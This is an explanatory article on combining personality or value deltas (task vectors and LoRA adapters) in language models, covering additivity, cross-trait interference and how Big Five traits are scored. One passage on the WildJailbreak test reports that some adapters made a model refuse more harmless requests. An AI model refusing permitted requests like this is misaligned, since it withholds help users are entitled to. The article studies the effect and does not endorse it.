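# Adding several personality or value deltas to one language model at once

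## What a trait delta is and what it means to add several

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are several billion numbers arranged in matrices. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights slightly. Developers use it to teach a model a task or to change its manner, for example to make it chattier or more careful. A trait delta is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning towards one personality trait or value and the weights before it. Some papers call it a personality vector or a task vector.

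A delta is a list of numbers, so researchers can add two deltas to the same starting model, without further training, in the hope of getting a model with both traits. Five traits that can each be high or low make 32 personalities, and ten deltas, one for high and one for low on each trait, are enough to produce all of them, as well as any strength in between. Researchers disagree about how well the combined model retains each trait.

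### Deltas and their sum

Let θ₀ stand for the starting weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning towards trait 1. The delta is the entry-by-entry difference:

δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

To combine n deltas, one multiplies each by its own coefficient λ and adds the results to the starting weights, the general form that appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025):

θ = θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂ + … + λₙδₙ

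With a single delta, a coefficient of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, 0.5 moves the weights half as far, 2 moves them twice as far, and a negative coefficient moves them in the opposite direction.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced this arithmetic for ordinary tasks in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), before it was applied to personality. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image-recognition model, separately on eight tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs, then added the deltas together. Models with two deltas added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight added, the model kept 91.2% at best. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting delta, which cut the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8% and left fluency almost unchanged.

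Results for personality may be worse than those numbers, because extraversion and agreeableness have to show in the same reply, while a photograph of a traffic sign requires only one of the eight skills.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied the method to personality in *Personality Vector*. They made ten deltas from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and found that changing the coefficient of a single delta adjusts how strongly the model expresses the trait. With the low-agreeableness delta at coefficient 1, the model wrote "I'm only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal", and at coefficient 2 it called the reader a pawn.

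### Low-rank adapters

Many trait deltas come in a compressed form called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained two thin matrices for each weight matrix they wanted to change. If the original matrix W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the changed matrix is

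W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α is a fixed scaling constant. The saving is large. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while its two factors at rank 64 have about 524,000 between them. The scaled product (α/r)BA is the trait delta for that matrix.

Adding two trait adapters therefore means adding two products, λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ (with the α/r folded into the coefficients). Because the factors of two adapters with the same rank also have matching shapes, it is tempting to add the factors first and multiply afterwards. That gives something else:

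(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither trait. Roughly, A determines which input features an adapter responds to, and B determines the response. So if adapter 1 is for extraversion and adapter 2 for agreeableness, B₁A₂ produces the extraversion response to the agreeableness adapter's input features, a connection neither adapter was trained to make. The factors are also partly arbitrary. Flipping the sign of every entry in both B and A leaves their product unchanged, but adding the flipped factors to the originals gives zero. An experimenter who sums factors will therefore see some interference caused by the summing rule itself.

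Halving both B and A quarters the delta, so a coefficient should be applied to only one of them. To keep the compact form, a programmer can set B₁ and B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on A₂, which reproduces the plain sum exactly, at up to twice the rank.

### Traits and values

Most work on trait deltas uses the Big Five, the most widely used trait model in psychology. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) lists the narrower facets that make up each trait. The table gives hypothetical examples of what an assistant might do at either pole of one facet per trait.

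| Trait (facet) | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (ideas) | Suggests a cuisine the user has never tried | Suggests the dish the user always cooks |
| Conscientiousness (order) | Turns a house move into a dated checklist | Tells the user to start packing and see how it goes |
| Extraversion (gregariousness) | Recommends joining a hiking club | Recommends a quiet walk alone |
| Agreeableness (tender-mindedness) | Breaks the news about a weak essay gently | Calls the essay bad and moves on |
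| Neuroticism (anxiety) | Frets and apologises after a failed bug fix | Notes the failure and tries something else |

The five traits overlap even in their definitions. Warmth and positive emotions count as facets of extraversion, and altruism and trust as facets of agreeableness, so a model that becomes friendlier has arguably changed on both.

A value delta would come from fine-tuning a model to treat something as important, rather than to behave in a certain manner. A delta for tradition might make a model give weight to family custom when a user plans a wedding, and one for benevolence might make it ask how the plan affects the people close to the user. The nearest published examples are probably two of the eleven personas that Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained into three open models in *Open Character Training*. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's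 good first, while the "loving" persona is gentle and validates feelings. Both made the models less inclined to arrogance, but the flourishing persona moved them towards ethics and away from flattery. Almost all the evidence about adding deltas comes from the Big Five traits, so applying it to values is a guess.

### Two ways to make a delta

The simpler recipe is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce replies that show the trait. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the standard collection of such replies, *BIG5-CHAT*. They used 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores, to train a generator for each trait to write like the high or the low scorers. A general chat model then wrote the next line of dialogue in 10,000 everyday social scenes, with the generator's next-token scores added to its own. Each scene received a high and a low reply for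 each of the five traits, giving 100,000 short dialogues.

The labels are decent but imperfect. When the team tested its generators on writing posts, a separate classifier recognised the intended level in 80.4% of them, compared with 59.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote on request. All ten deltas will also learn whatever the ten sets have in common, including their scenes and one-line format.

The training data can also be preference pairs instead of single replies. Each pair has a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Li and colleagues also tried DPO, using the opposite pole's reply as the rejected one. Models trained with DPO and models given supervised training did not differ substantially on trait questionnaires, but they did on reasoning tests. The 70-billion-parameter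 Llama model averaged 59.8 on mathematics before either kind of training, 59.4 after supervised training towards high neuroticism, and 22.1 after DPO towards the same pole.

Preference pairs are also the core of character training, the stage at which AI companies shape an assistant's personality. According to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the companies have published little about how they do it, and Maiya and colleagues gave the first open version. Their method starts with a constitution of about ten handwritten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". In each pair, the preferred reply comes from a larger teacher model that is given the constitution, and the rejected reply comes from the model being trained, which answers without it.

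After DPO on these pairs, the model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, producing 12,000 transcripts in total. Supervised training on these transcripts then deepens the persona. Both stages train rank-64 adapters, which the team then merges into one.

An adapter trained to raise a trait is called an amplifier, and one trained to lower it is called a suppressor. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes both kinds of adapter for the Big Five personality traits, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

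### How researchers score a model's personality

Psychologists measure the Big Five with questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, has 44 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Some are reverse-keyed, so agreement lowers the score. These tests work poorly on language models. Lee and colleagues gave the BFI to eight models, which refused 53.9% of the items on average when answering in free text. When the team reversed the order of the options, 62% of the answers changed.

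Models may also tend to agree with items regardless of their content. *Personality in weight space*, a study of 134 trait adapters, found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the 28 forward items an average rating of 4.64 with no adapter added. A delta that makes a model slightly more likely to agree with everything can therefore look like a trait effect.

Sun and colleagues avoided the refusals by asking each question in a conversational interview ("Are you sometimes shy or inhibited?") and letting the model answer in its own words. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human judges. But the researchers had prompted the model to imagine being a real person, so the scores describe a model that was already role-playing.

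Lee and colleagues tried another approach with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. In one extraversion item, someone who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends has made the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options are sociable (keep the group walks, invite a friend to a mindfulness class) and two are solitary. Refusals nearly disappeared, but answers were still sensitive to wording, and swapping the options changed about a third of them.

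Free text is the third kind of evidence, and the noisiest. Sun and colleagues asked each model for a 300-word self-introduction and counted categories of words with the text-analysis program LIWC. Even when they set all five traits by prompt, the word scores correlated with the intended levels at only 0.29 on average, compared with 0.83 for the interview. Their extraversion and agreeableness scores also both include positive tone, so a delta that only made the prose more cheerful would change both.

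### Three ways a sum can go wrong

If someone adds an extraversion amplifier and an agreeableness amplifier to one model, working out their effects requires comparing four models. In the table below, the starting scores and each delta's effect on the trait it targets are rounded from the interview results of Sun and colleagues. The other four numbers are invented for illustration.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
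|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| With extraversion delta | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| With agreeableness delta | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| With both | 4.2 | 4.7 |

A delta can raise its trait less when it is combined with another delta. The extraversion delta raises extraversion by 1.7 points alone, to 4.5, but by only 1.0 on top of the agreeableness delta, from 3.2 to 4.2. Comparing the final scores of 4.2 and 4.5 would understate the loss, because the agreeableness delta also raises extraversion. Agreeableness also seems to gain less, 0.3 points instead of 0.5, but it started at 4.2 on a scale that stops at 5, so the ceiling may explain some of that shortfall.

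Sun and colleagues report that, for real deltas, the correlation between coefficient and trait score fell from above 0.9 with one delta to about 0.58 with five. This drop is a real concern, but probably a smaller one than it looks, because they varied single deltas up to a coefficient of 2 and sums of five only up to 0.4, and a narrow range lowers a correlation by itself.

A delta for one trait can also change another trait. In the table, the agreeableness delta raises extraversion by 0.4 without an extraversion delta. This cross-trait effect is a property of the single delta, and it would carry over into the sum even if the two deltas added perfectly. Interference, which can occur with or without cross-trait effects, is a change in a delta's effect when other deltas are present.

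The model can also lose competence. Sun and colleagues found no notable change in instruction-following with one delta at any coefficient up to 2. With five deltas, instruction-following dropped once the coefficients summed to more than 2. Five traits at full strength would sum to 5, so equal coefficients could be at most 0.4 each to stay within that limit. If the same limit held for two deltas, which they did not test, extraversion and agreeableness could both just reach full strength.

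A loss of competence can look like a weakened trait, so trait scores mean little without a competence test. For example, a model that rambles, or that answers a question about shyness by saying that as an AI it has no feelings, may get a middling score on every trait.

### Four views of how traits combine

The most optimistic view, which *Persona Cartography* supports, is that trait adapters add approximately like independent dials, with each coefficient setting its own trait. Sun and colleagues hold that the deltas interfere because they share content. On their view, this overlap shows in the deltas' cosine similarity (how nearly two deltas point the same way), and merging methods such as TIES and DARE may reduce it. A third view is that traits stay coupled even when their directions are perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) lends this some support, because it finds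 that traits occupy a shared low-rank subspace of a model's internal activations. The last view is that combinations must be learned. *P-Tailor* (Dan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this by training a set of adapters together with a penalty that pushes each to specialise in a different trait.

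## The view that traits add like independent dials

If traits add like independent dials, someone who wants a very conscientious and slightly extraverted assistant can get roughly that by adding the conscientiousness delta at coefficient 1 and the extraversion delta at 0.3. Luke Baines and six colleagues make the strongest case for this view in *Persona Cartography* (July 2026). They wanted "many independent dials" because retraining a model for every new personality is expensive and the effect of a prompt fades. In their 15-turn conversations, a system prompt lowered the model's openness at first, but the score drifted back to its starting level, while an adapter kept it low throughout. They conclude that each adapter "combines approximately additively with other adapters".

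Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *PERSONA* for activation steering, which adds directions to a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights. They find that personality traits correspond to approximately perpendicular directions.

Additive and independent are different properties. Write s(a, b) for a model's score on some trait when one adapter has coefficient a and another has coefficient b. The adapters are additive if, for every trait,

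s(a, b) − s(0, 0) = [s(a, 0) − s(0, 0)] + [s(0, b) − s(0, 0)]

so the change from both together equals the sum of the separate changes. They are independent if, in addition, each adapter moves only its own trait. An extraversion adapter that always lowers conscientiousness by half a point could be perfectly additive and still be a poor dial.

### The training recipe

Baines's team started from the character-training method of Maiya and colleagues. For each Big Five trait, they wrote two simple constitutions, one describing the model as high on the trait and the other as low. Each also describes the model as unlike the opposite pole and as not varying on the other four traits. This gave five amplifiers and five suppressors. The team also trained a control adapter, whose constitution describes the model as not varying on any of the five traits.

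The main change in *Persona Cartography* is to the preference pairs. Suppose a user asks how to start clearing a messy desk, and the target is high conscientiousness. The original method would pair the teacher model's reply, perhaps a filing plan, with the trained model's own. The two replies differ in orderliness, but also in length, vocabulary and other features of each model's style, and DPO trains the model on all of those differences. In *Persona Cartography*, the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, writes both replies, so its style appears in both and should mostly cancel out.

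The team reports that this change gave a cleaner direction, reduced the correlations between traits, and helped amplifiers and suppressors push in opposite directions (in the finished weights, each amplifier has a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor). This is probably because the teacher's habits cancel out. The cancelling matters especially when adapters are added together, because if all ten had learned to write like GLM, a model with five of them would have that change in style added five times.

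The team kept the supervised stage that follows the preference stage. The recipe seems fairly robust. Replacing the teacher, GLM, with DeepSeek-V3.2 produced adapters that behaved essentially the same, and the rank-64 adapters still changed their traits strongly when the team reduced them to rank 1.

The team trained adapters for six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Only the Llama model went through the full set of tests, which included the TRAIT questionnaire, a language-model judge that scored free text for each trait from −4 to 4, a coherence judge, and three capability benchmarks. For the other five models, the team ran only TRAIT and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The evidence that the method works across model families therefore comes mostly from answers to multiple-choice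 questions.

### What each adapter does alone

On Llama, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, with little or no loss of capability. Adapters also worked with negative coefficients. Gemma-3-27B's responses become frantic when it is given an impossible puzzle. The neuroticism suppressor made them calmer, and so did the neuroticism amplifier with a coefficient of −1.

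The team concedes that the adapters also moved other traits. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, an independent retraining from September 2026, gives an idea of how much. It used the original trait descriptions to train ten adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, with the preference stage only. All ten moved their own trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other. The table shows the five amplifiers. Each number is the change as a percentage of the room left on a scale from 1 to 7. The neuroticism numbers are the emotional stability scores with the sign reversed.

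| Amplifier | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +68 | −35 | −7 | −6 | +13 |
| Conscientiousness | −8 | +35 | −4 | −5 | −8 |
| Extraversion | −28 | −35 | +64 | +39 | +12 |
| Agreeableness | −27 | −26 | +7 | +60 | −19 |
| Neuroticism | −16 | −22 | −12 | 0 | +26 |

Each row is based on 24 replies from a single training run, so the small numbers may be noise. The overall pattern is probably real, because *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) built the dials in four different ways and found each time that seven or eight of the ten moved their own trait more than any other. *Do the Dials Turn One Thing*, from the same project, concludes that the original claim holds but that suppressors behave worse than the amplifiers shown in the table.

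Conscientiousness falls in every row except its own. If someone added the openness, extraversion and agreeableness amplifiers at full strength and their effects added perfectly, conscientiousness would drop by 96% of the available room, or 4.4 points, from the unmodified Qwen model's 5.59 to about 1.2. The resulting assistant would be curious, sociable and warm, but very poor at planning.

Additivity would still be useful, because it would make such side effects predictable. If effects also grow in proportion to the coefficients, one can write them as a five-by-five matrix M, like the table above but in scale points. A set of coefficients λ then changes the five scores by Mλ, and the coefficients for a desired change t are

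λ = M⁻¹t

Correcting for side effects may require large coefficients. The conscientiousness amplifier raised the Qwen model's score by only half a point, so undoing a fall of 4.4 points would take a coefficient of about 9. That estimate is probably too high, because the model started at 5.59 out of 7, which left little room for the amplifier to raise its score. Even so, each correction adds to the total coefficient, and the model may not tolerate the increase.

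### What happens in combination

The team's simplest test added two adapters to Llama, a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier. The combined model's conscientiousness was close to its score with the suppressor alone, and its extraversion differed only slightly from its score with the amplifier alone. Neither adapter seems to have masked the other's effect.

This result supports independence more directly than additivity. In the Qwen retraining, the conscientiousness suppressor lowered conscientiousness by 48% of the available room, and the extraversion amplifier lowered it by 35%. If the effects were additive, the combined fall would be 83%, whereas a combined score close to the suppressor's own would mean something had interfered. On Llama, the extraversion amplifier may have had little effect on conscientiousness, in which case the result fits both independence and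 additivity. On the three traits that neither adapter targeted, the combined model behaved roughly like the single-adapter models, but the team says effects there are harder to predict.

A grid of coefficients is more informative than a single combination because it shows whether one dial still works at each setting of the other. The team made such a grid for the openness and neuroticism amplifiers, including negative coefficients, and could change the two traits relatively independently. Judging by the Qwen results, this was a fairly easy pair, because each amplifier moved the other's trait by 13% or 16%. Extraversion and agreeableness would be a harder pair.

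Some indirect evidence also supports this view. A second adapter added to a model runs on weights it was not trained on, so a fragile adapter would fail in combination. The team tested for this fragility by mixing Llama's chat-trained weights with those of its base version, which has had no chat training. The adapters still worked on a model only a quarter of the way from the base version to the chat version.

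The experiment with five adapters used MMLU to measure damage to the model's accuracy rather than changes in its personality. The team added one adapter for each trait, either an amplifier or a suppressor, with random coefficients. All the deltas have roughly the same length, so the sum of the coefficients is a reasonable measure of how much was added in total. Llama probably loses little accuracy up to a sum of about 2. Beyond that, a loss becomes much more likely, though its size varies considerably with the adapters chosen.

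Sun and colleagues found the same limit of about 2 for instruction-following on the same Llama model, using deltas made with a different method. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because a coefficient of 1 does not mean the same amount of change in both studies. Larger models lost much less accuracy as the team increased the strength of a single trait, and the team suggests that these models might tolerate more than five adapters at useful strengths.

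### The safety result

The team tested refusals using WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, together with harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. The agreeableness amplifier made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones. The conscientiousness amplifier changed both rates only slightly. No single adapter reduced compliance with harmful requests while keeping needless refusals low.

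Adding the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers together did both. Harmful compliance fell, and refusals of harmless requests rose very little.

This result supports combining adapters but fits poorly with additivity. If the effects on refusals had added, the combined model should have kept nearly all the needless refusals that came with agreeableness, because conscientiousness alone hardly changed them. Part of the gain may come from the coefficients the team used to scale the two adapters, since a weaker agreeableness adapter might cause fewer needless refusals by itself. Refusal is also a yes-or-no decision, so two smooth changes in character could produce a sudden change in the refusal rate. Either way, someone who knew only the single-adapter results would not have predicted the combined result.

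### The control adapter

The control adapter should have left the five traits unchanged, but it changed the model's behaviour. The clearest case was a test in which a user tells Llama that its correct answer is wrong. The control adapter affected the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did, so most of the apparent effect of agreeableness on that test may come from the training itself. The team suggests that being told not to vary may itself shift a model's personality, or that something else in the training is responsible.

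The Qwen retraining hints at something similar. Its openness amplifier lowered conscientiousness by 35% of the available room, and its openness suppressor lowered it by 13%. There is no obvious reason for adapters trained towards opposite poles of openness to both lower conscientiousness, unless they share an effect of training or almost any disturbance lowers a score that starts high.

Shared effects matter more in a sum than in a single adapter. Suppose each delta is a part c that comes from the recipe plus a part tᵢ that comes from the trait. Then

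λ₁δ₁ + … + λₙδₙ = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)c + λ₁t₁ + … + λₙtₙ

Five adapters at 0.4 each together have twice the recipe's effect of one adapter at full strength, while each trait appears at less than half strength. If the trait parts are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is only about 0.9 times as long as a single one at full strength. This might be why damage depends on the sum of the coefficients. One could test this guess by checking whether the length of the combined delta predicts MMLU losses better than that sum does.

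### Whether other traits would make better dials

The team offers several reasons why its adapters affect each other's traits. The teacher may introduce associations between traits into the training pairs, for instance by portraying extraverts as careless. The Big Five are also somewhat correlated in people, and they may not be the natural axes of a language model's character.

To look for better axes, the team collected 2,500 conversations with Llama, gave the model a 72-item questionnaire at the end of each, and ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose answers vary together. The four factors were tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. But the adapters trained to raise or lower initiative did not change that trait alone either. The one trained to lower it was weak and poorly targeted, and both reduced epistemic caution.

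Choosing convenient traits can also make independence look easier to achieve than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the research question behind *Persona Cartography* before the paper was public. The agent chose five styles (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and, in its final review, called them "the friendliest possible case". David Africa, one of Baines's co-authors, rejected the agent's paper, partly because the traits looked hand-picked and the results did not extend to ten traits. The Big Five are a fairer test, since psychologists chose them for other reasons.

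### How far the results support additivity

Ten adapters allow 40 pairs that target different traits, and 32 combinations of all five traits. The main evidence about trait scores when adapters are combined comes from two of those pairs, on one model with 8 billion parameters. This is decent evidence that two adapters at moderate coefficients will each keep most of their effect. It is much weaker evidence about the untargeted traits, where small errors from each adapter could add up. The five-adapter experiment shows how much combined modification a model can tolerate, but it doesn't show that all five traits are expressed.

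A reasonable first guess is therefore that the effects of two traits roughly add, but anyone building a mixed personality should check this by testing the finished model.

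## The view that trait deltas interfere because they share content

Sun and colleagues built and tested every high and low combination of the Big Five. They found that a coefficient controls its trait much less closely when four other deltas are present. They attribute this to the deltas having much of their change in common, so that a model given all five receives the shared part five times.

The trait deltas overlap a lot, but it is less clear whether the overlap weakens the traits, because the evidence for weakening comes from comparing two very different ranges of coefficients.

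### The experiment

The team fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once for each pole of each trait, on the 10,000 BIG5-CHAT dialogues for that pole. Each of the ten deltas is therefore a full-size weight change, not a low-rank adapter. Each run took about 40 minutes on two A100 chips.

Sun and colleagues first tested each of the ten deltas alone, at 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, which made 200 models. For the mixtures, they took one delta per trait, either high or low, which gives 32 combinations. They built each combination at coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which made 128 models. All five deltas in a mixture had the same coefficient, so no model was, say, strongly extraverted and slightly anxious.

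The ceiling of 0.4 keeps the sum of the coefficients within the limit of 2 for instruction-following, which the team measured with the AlpacaEval test. When they added five deltas at 0.5 each, a sum of 2.5, scores fell.

The correlation that fell from above 0.9 to about 0.58 is between each trait's interview score and its coefficient, presumably with low-pole coefficients counted as negative, as in the team's graphs. With five deltas simply added, the correlation ranged from 0.42 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 0.55 with five deltas.

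### What the deltas have in common

To find a reason for the interference, the team compared the directions of the ten deltas and found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the set. Two random directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so the deltas overlap a great deal. Even deltas for opposite poles of a trait, such as high and low extraversion, point partly the same way, so what those two share cannot be a level of extraversion.

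Sun and colleagues suggest that every delta also teaches the model to express itself in conversation. The training data make this plausible, since all ten sets share their scenes and one-line format. (A high cosine can have other causes, including the training set-up itself.)

The team's subtraction test is probably better evidence of shared content than the cosines. If a delta contained only its trait, subtracting the low-extraversion delta should make the model more extraverted. The table shows the interview scores after the team subtracted each delta at full strength.

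| Trait | Starting model | High delta subtracted | Low delta subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Every score in the last column is below the starting model's, although the team writes that subtracting a low-trait delta increased the score. Subtracting the high-trait delta always lowers the score more, so the trait does have some effect. For openness, subtracting the high delta lowers the score by 1.96 points and subtracting the low delta lowers it by 0.80. The average of the two falls, 1.38, is common to both poles, and half their difference, 0.58, depends on the pole. The common part is larger for all five traits.

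This may be because models began to answer interview questions with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings" after a subtraction. A judge rating such a speaker's extraversion or anxiety will tend to give low scores on every trait. So the deltas seem to share something like a willingness to talk as a person, and subtracting any of them removes it. A useful control would be to subtract a delta trained on the same scenes with neutral replies. If the scores fell by about the same amount, that would show that the shared content comes from the dialogue format and not from personality.

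### How a shared component grows in a sum

Suppose five deltas each have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.3. The squared length of their sum is the five squared lengths plus the 20 inner products between different deltas:

5 × 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 11

The simplest structure that gives these cosines is the split into a shared part and a trait part used earlier, now with c and every tᵢ of length 1 and perpendicular to one another:

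δᵢ = √0.3 c + √0.7 tᵢ

The five shared parts point in the same direction, so their sum has a squared length of (5 × √0.3)² = 7.5. The trait parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add to 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The shared component therefore makes up 68% of the summed delta's squared length (7.5 out of 11), compared with 30% of a single delta's. It would make up 46% with two deltas and 81% with ten.

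Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, describe the same effect in merged models generally and call it over-counting. They look at how far a sum moves along the direction of one of its own deltas. For deltas of equal length, this distance, as a multiple of that delta's length, is 1 plus its cosines with all the others, which is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 in this example. The sum therefore moves more than twice as far in each delta's direction as that delta does alone, and the excess is all shared content. In a merge of eight image-classification models, the overlaps were mostly positive and largest in the directions where the merged change was strongest. Shrinking the inflated directions improved plain summing by 13.0%.

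Each trait part tᵢ is present in the sum at exactly the strength its coefficient gives it, so overlap alone would not make extraversion weaker. The shared component could still weaken it indirectly. If the shared component is what damages the model, all the coefficients have to be lowered, which weakens every trait part. The shared manner may also become so strong that it hides the differences between traits, but this requires the model to respond non-linearly, which the cosines cannot show.

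### Whether the shared component causes the damage

The AlpacaEval results provide a rough check. The table applies the example above to the models the team tested, assuming every delta has length 1 and every cosine is 0.3.

| Model | Sum of coefficients | Total length | Shared part | Each trait part | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delta at 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.67 | Steady |
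| Five deltas at 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.33 | Roughly steady |
| Five deltas at 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.37 | 0.42 | Lower |

The size of the shared part fits the pattern of damage, since it is largest in the one model that got worse. The total size of the change does not, because the single delta at 2.0 moved the weights further than the five at 0.5 and did no noticeable harm. That comparison would fail if the real cosines averaged more than about 0.55, because the five deltas together would then be longer than the single one. If the shared part is the cause, the limit of 2 has nothing to do with mixing traits, and a single delta might cause the same damage at 2.5, a strength the team did not test.

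A rival explanation is that deltas do damage where they differ. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, define interference as the variance between deltas at each weight. They combine this variance with the coefficient and the number of deltas to calculate a risk score before merging. Across 22 merges, mostly of models specialized in subjects such as mathematics and code, a threshold on the score flagged five of the seven that collapsed and none of the fifteen that did not. The team then correctly predicted the outcomes of twelve of fourteen further merges.

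By this measure, more overlap means less interference. Five unit-length deltas with cosines of 0.3 have an interference of 1 − 11/25 = 0.56, while five perpendicular ones have 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. But the measure would not detect the problem that Sun and colleagues describe. Five identical deltas have zero interference by definition, although adding them at full strength is the same as adding one at a coefficient of 5. Specialists in mathematics and code probably have less in common than ten personalities trained on the same scenes, so the main danger could be disagreement for the specialists and over-counting for the personalities.

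*Persona Cartography* gives a reason for caution about the overlap account. If overlap causes the interference, a recipe with less of it should have a higher limit. The paper's recipe removes much of the shared writing style, yet Llama reached the same limit of about 2. This does not refute the account, because coefficients in the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Whether control really got worse

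The fall from above 0.9 to 0.58 is the main evidence that traits interfere, but the narrower range of coefficients may explain much of it. If scores rise steadily with the coefficient but scatter by a fixed amount, the rise is much harder to see between −0.4 and 0.4 than between −2 and 2.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Counting low poles as negative, the single-delta coefficients have a standard deviation of about 1.20 and the five-delta coefficients one of about 0.27, so the ratio u is 0.23. If r is the correlation over the wide range, the standard formula for the correlation over the narrow range is

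r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

| Correlation from −2.0 to 2.0 | Expected correlation from −0.4 to 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.98 | 0.75 |

If the single-delta correlation were 0.95, the narrower range alone would lower it to 0.57, almost exactly what Sun and colleagues found with five deltas. They report only that the single-delta correlation was above 0.9, so the narrower range could explain the whole drop without any interference.

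It probably does not account for that much. The formula assumes a straight line, but trait scores flatten out as they approach 1 or 5. Some of the apparent scatter over the wide range comes from this curve, which would matter less at coefficients near zero. The team could settle the question with existing models, because 40 of its 200 single-delta models have coefficients between 0.1 and 0.4. The correlation across those 40 models is the proper comparison for 0.58.

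Even a real drop would not show that deltas interfere. Suppose each of the other four deltas moves extraversion half as far as the extraversion delta does, up for one pole and down for the other, and that all these effects add perfectly with no noise. Across the 128 models, extraversion would then correlate with its own coefficient at only 0.71. The extraversion delta would still have its full effect, and all the scatter would come from effects on extraversion that the other deltas also have when applied alone.

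The correlations cannot separate these cases because they compare each trait only with its own coefficient. They do not show whether a high-agreeableness delta also makes the model more extraverted, or which pairs of traits interfere. Fitting each trait score to all five coefficients at once would be more informative. It would estimate each delta's effect on its own trait, which could be compared with its effect when added alone, and its effect on the other four traits.

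### Related deltas in other settings

Better evidence that similar deltas interfere comes from work on ordinary skills. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of deltas at 36 combinations of coefficients and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those expected if the deltas' effects added exactly. They divided the difference by how far the model had moved from its starting point. Unlike the correlations of Sun and colleagues, this measure removes each delta's own nonlinear response to its coefficient.

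The discrepancy was larger when the two deltas were more closely related. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a code delta to a random direction of the same length gave a discrepancy of 0.5% or less. The discrepancy was 2.5% for code with mathematics and 8.5% for code with safety training. It was highest, at 9.3%, for two code deltas from separate training runs, although the team had expected two versions of the same skill to add well. Part of the 9.3% may be overshoot, since adding two near-copies amounts to doubling one delta.

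This pattern supports Sun and colleagues' argument, because ten personalities trained on the same scenes are closely related. But their argument also relies on cosine similarity to gauge interference. Zhu and colleagues checked several summaries of the weights, including cosine similarity, and none predicted the discrepancy for new pairs of skills. So two trait deltas with a cosine of 0.4 will not necessarily interfere more than two with a cosine of 0.3.

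### Removing the overlap

Sun and colleagues tried existing merging methods on their sums, and one of them, DARE, raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.65. As a more thorough remedy, they propose making personality deltas perpendicular to one another from the start. In the example above, this would cut the squared length of the sum from 11 to 5 and leave no shared component to build up.

A direct test would be to train perpendicular weight deltas for the Big Five and add them, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest attempts use other kinds of models or directions.

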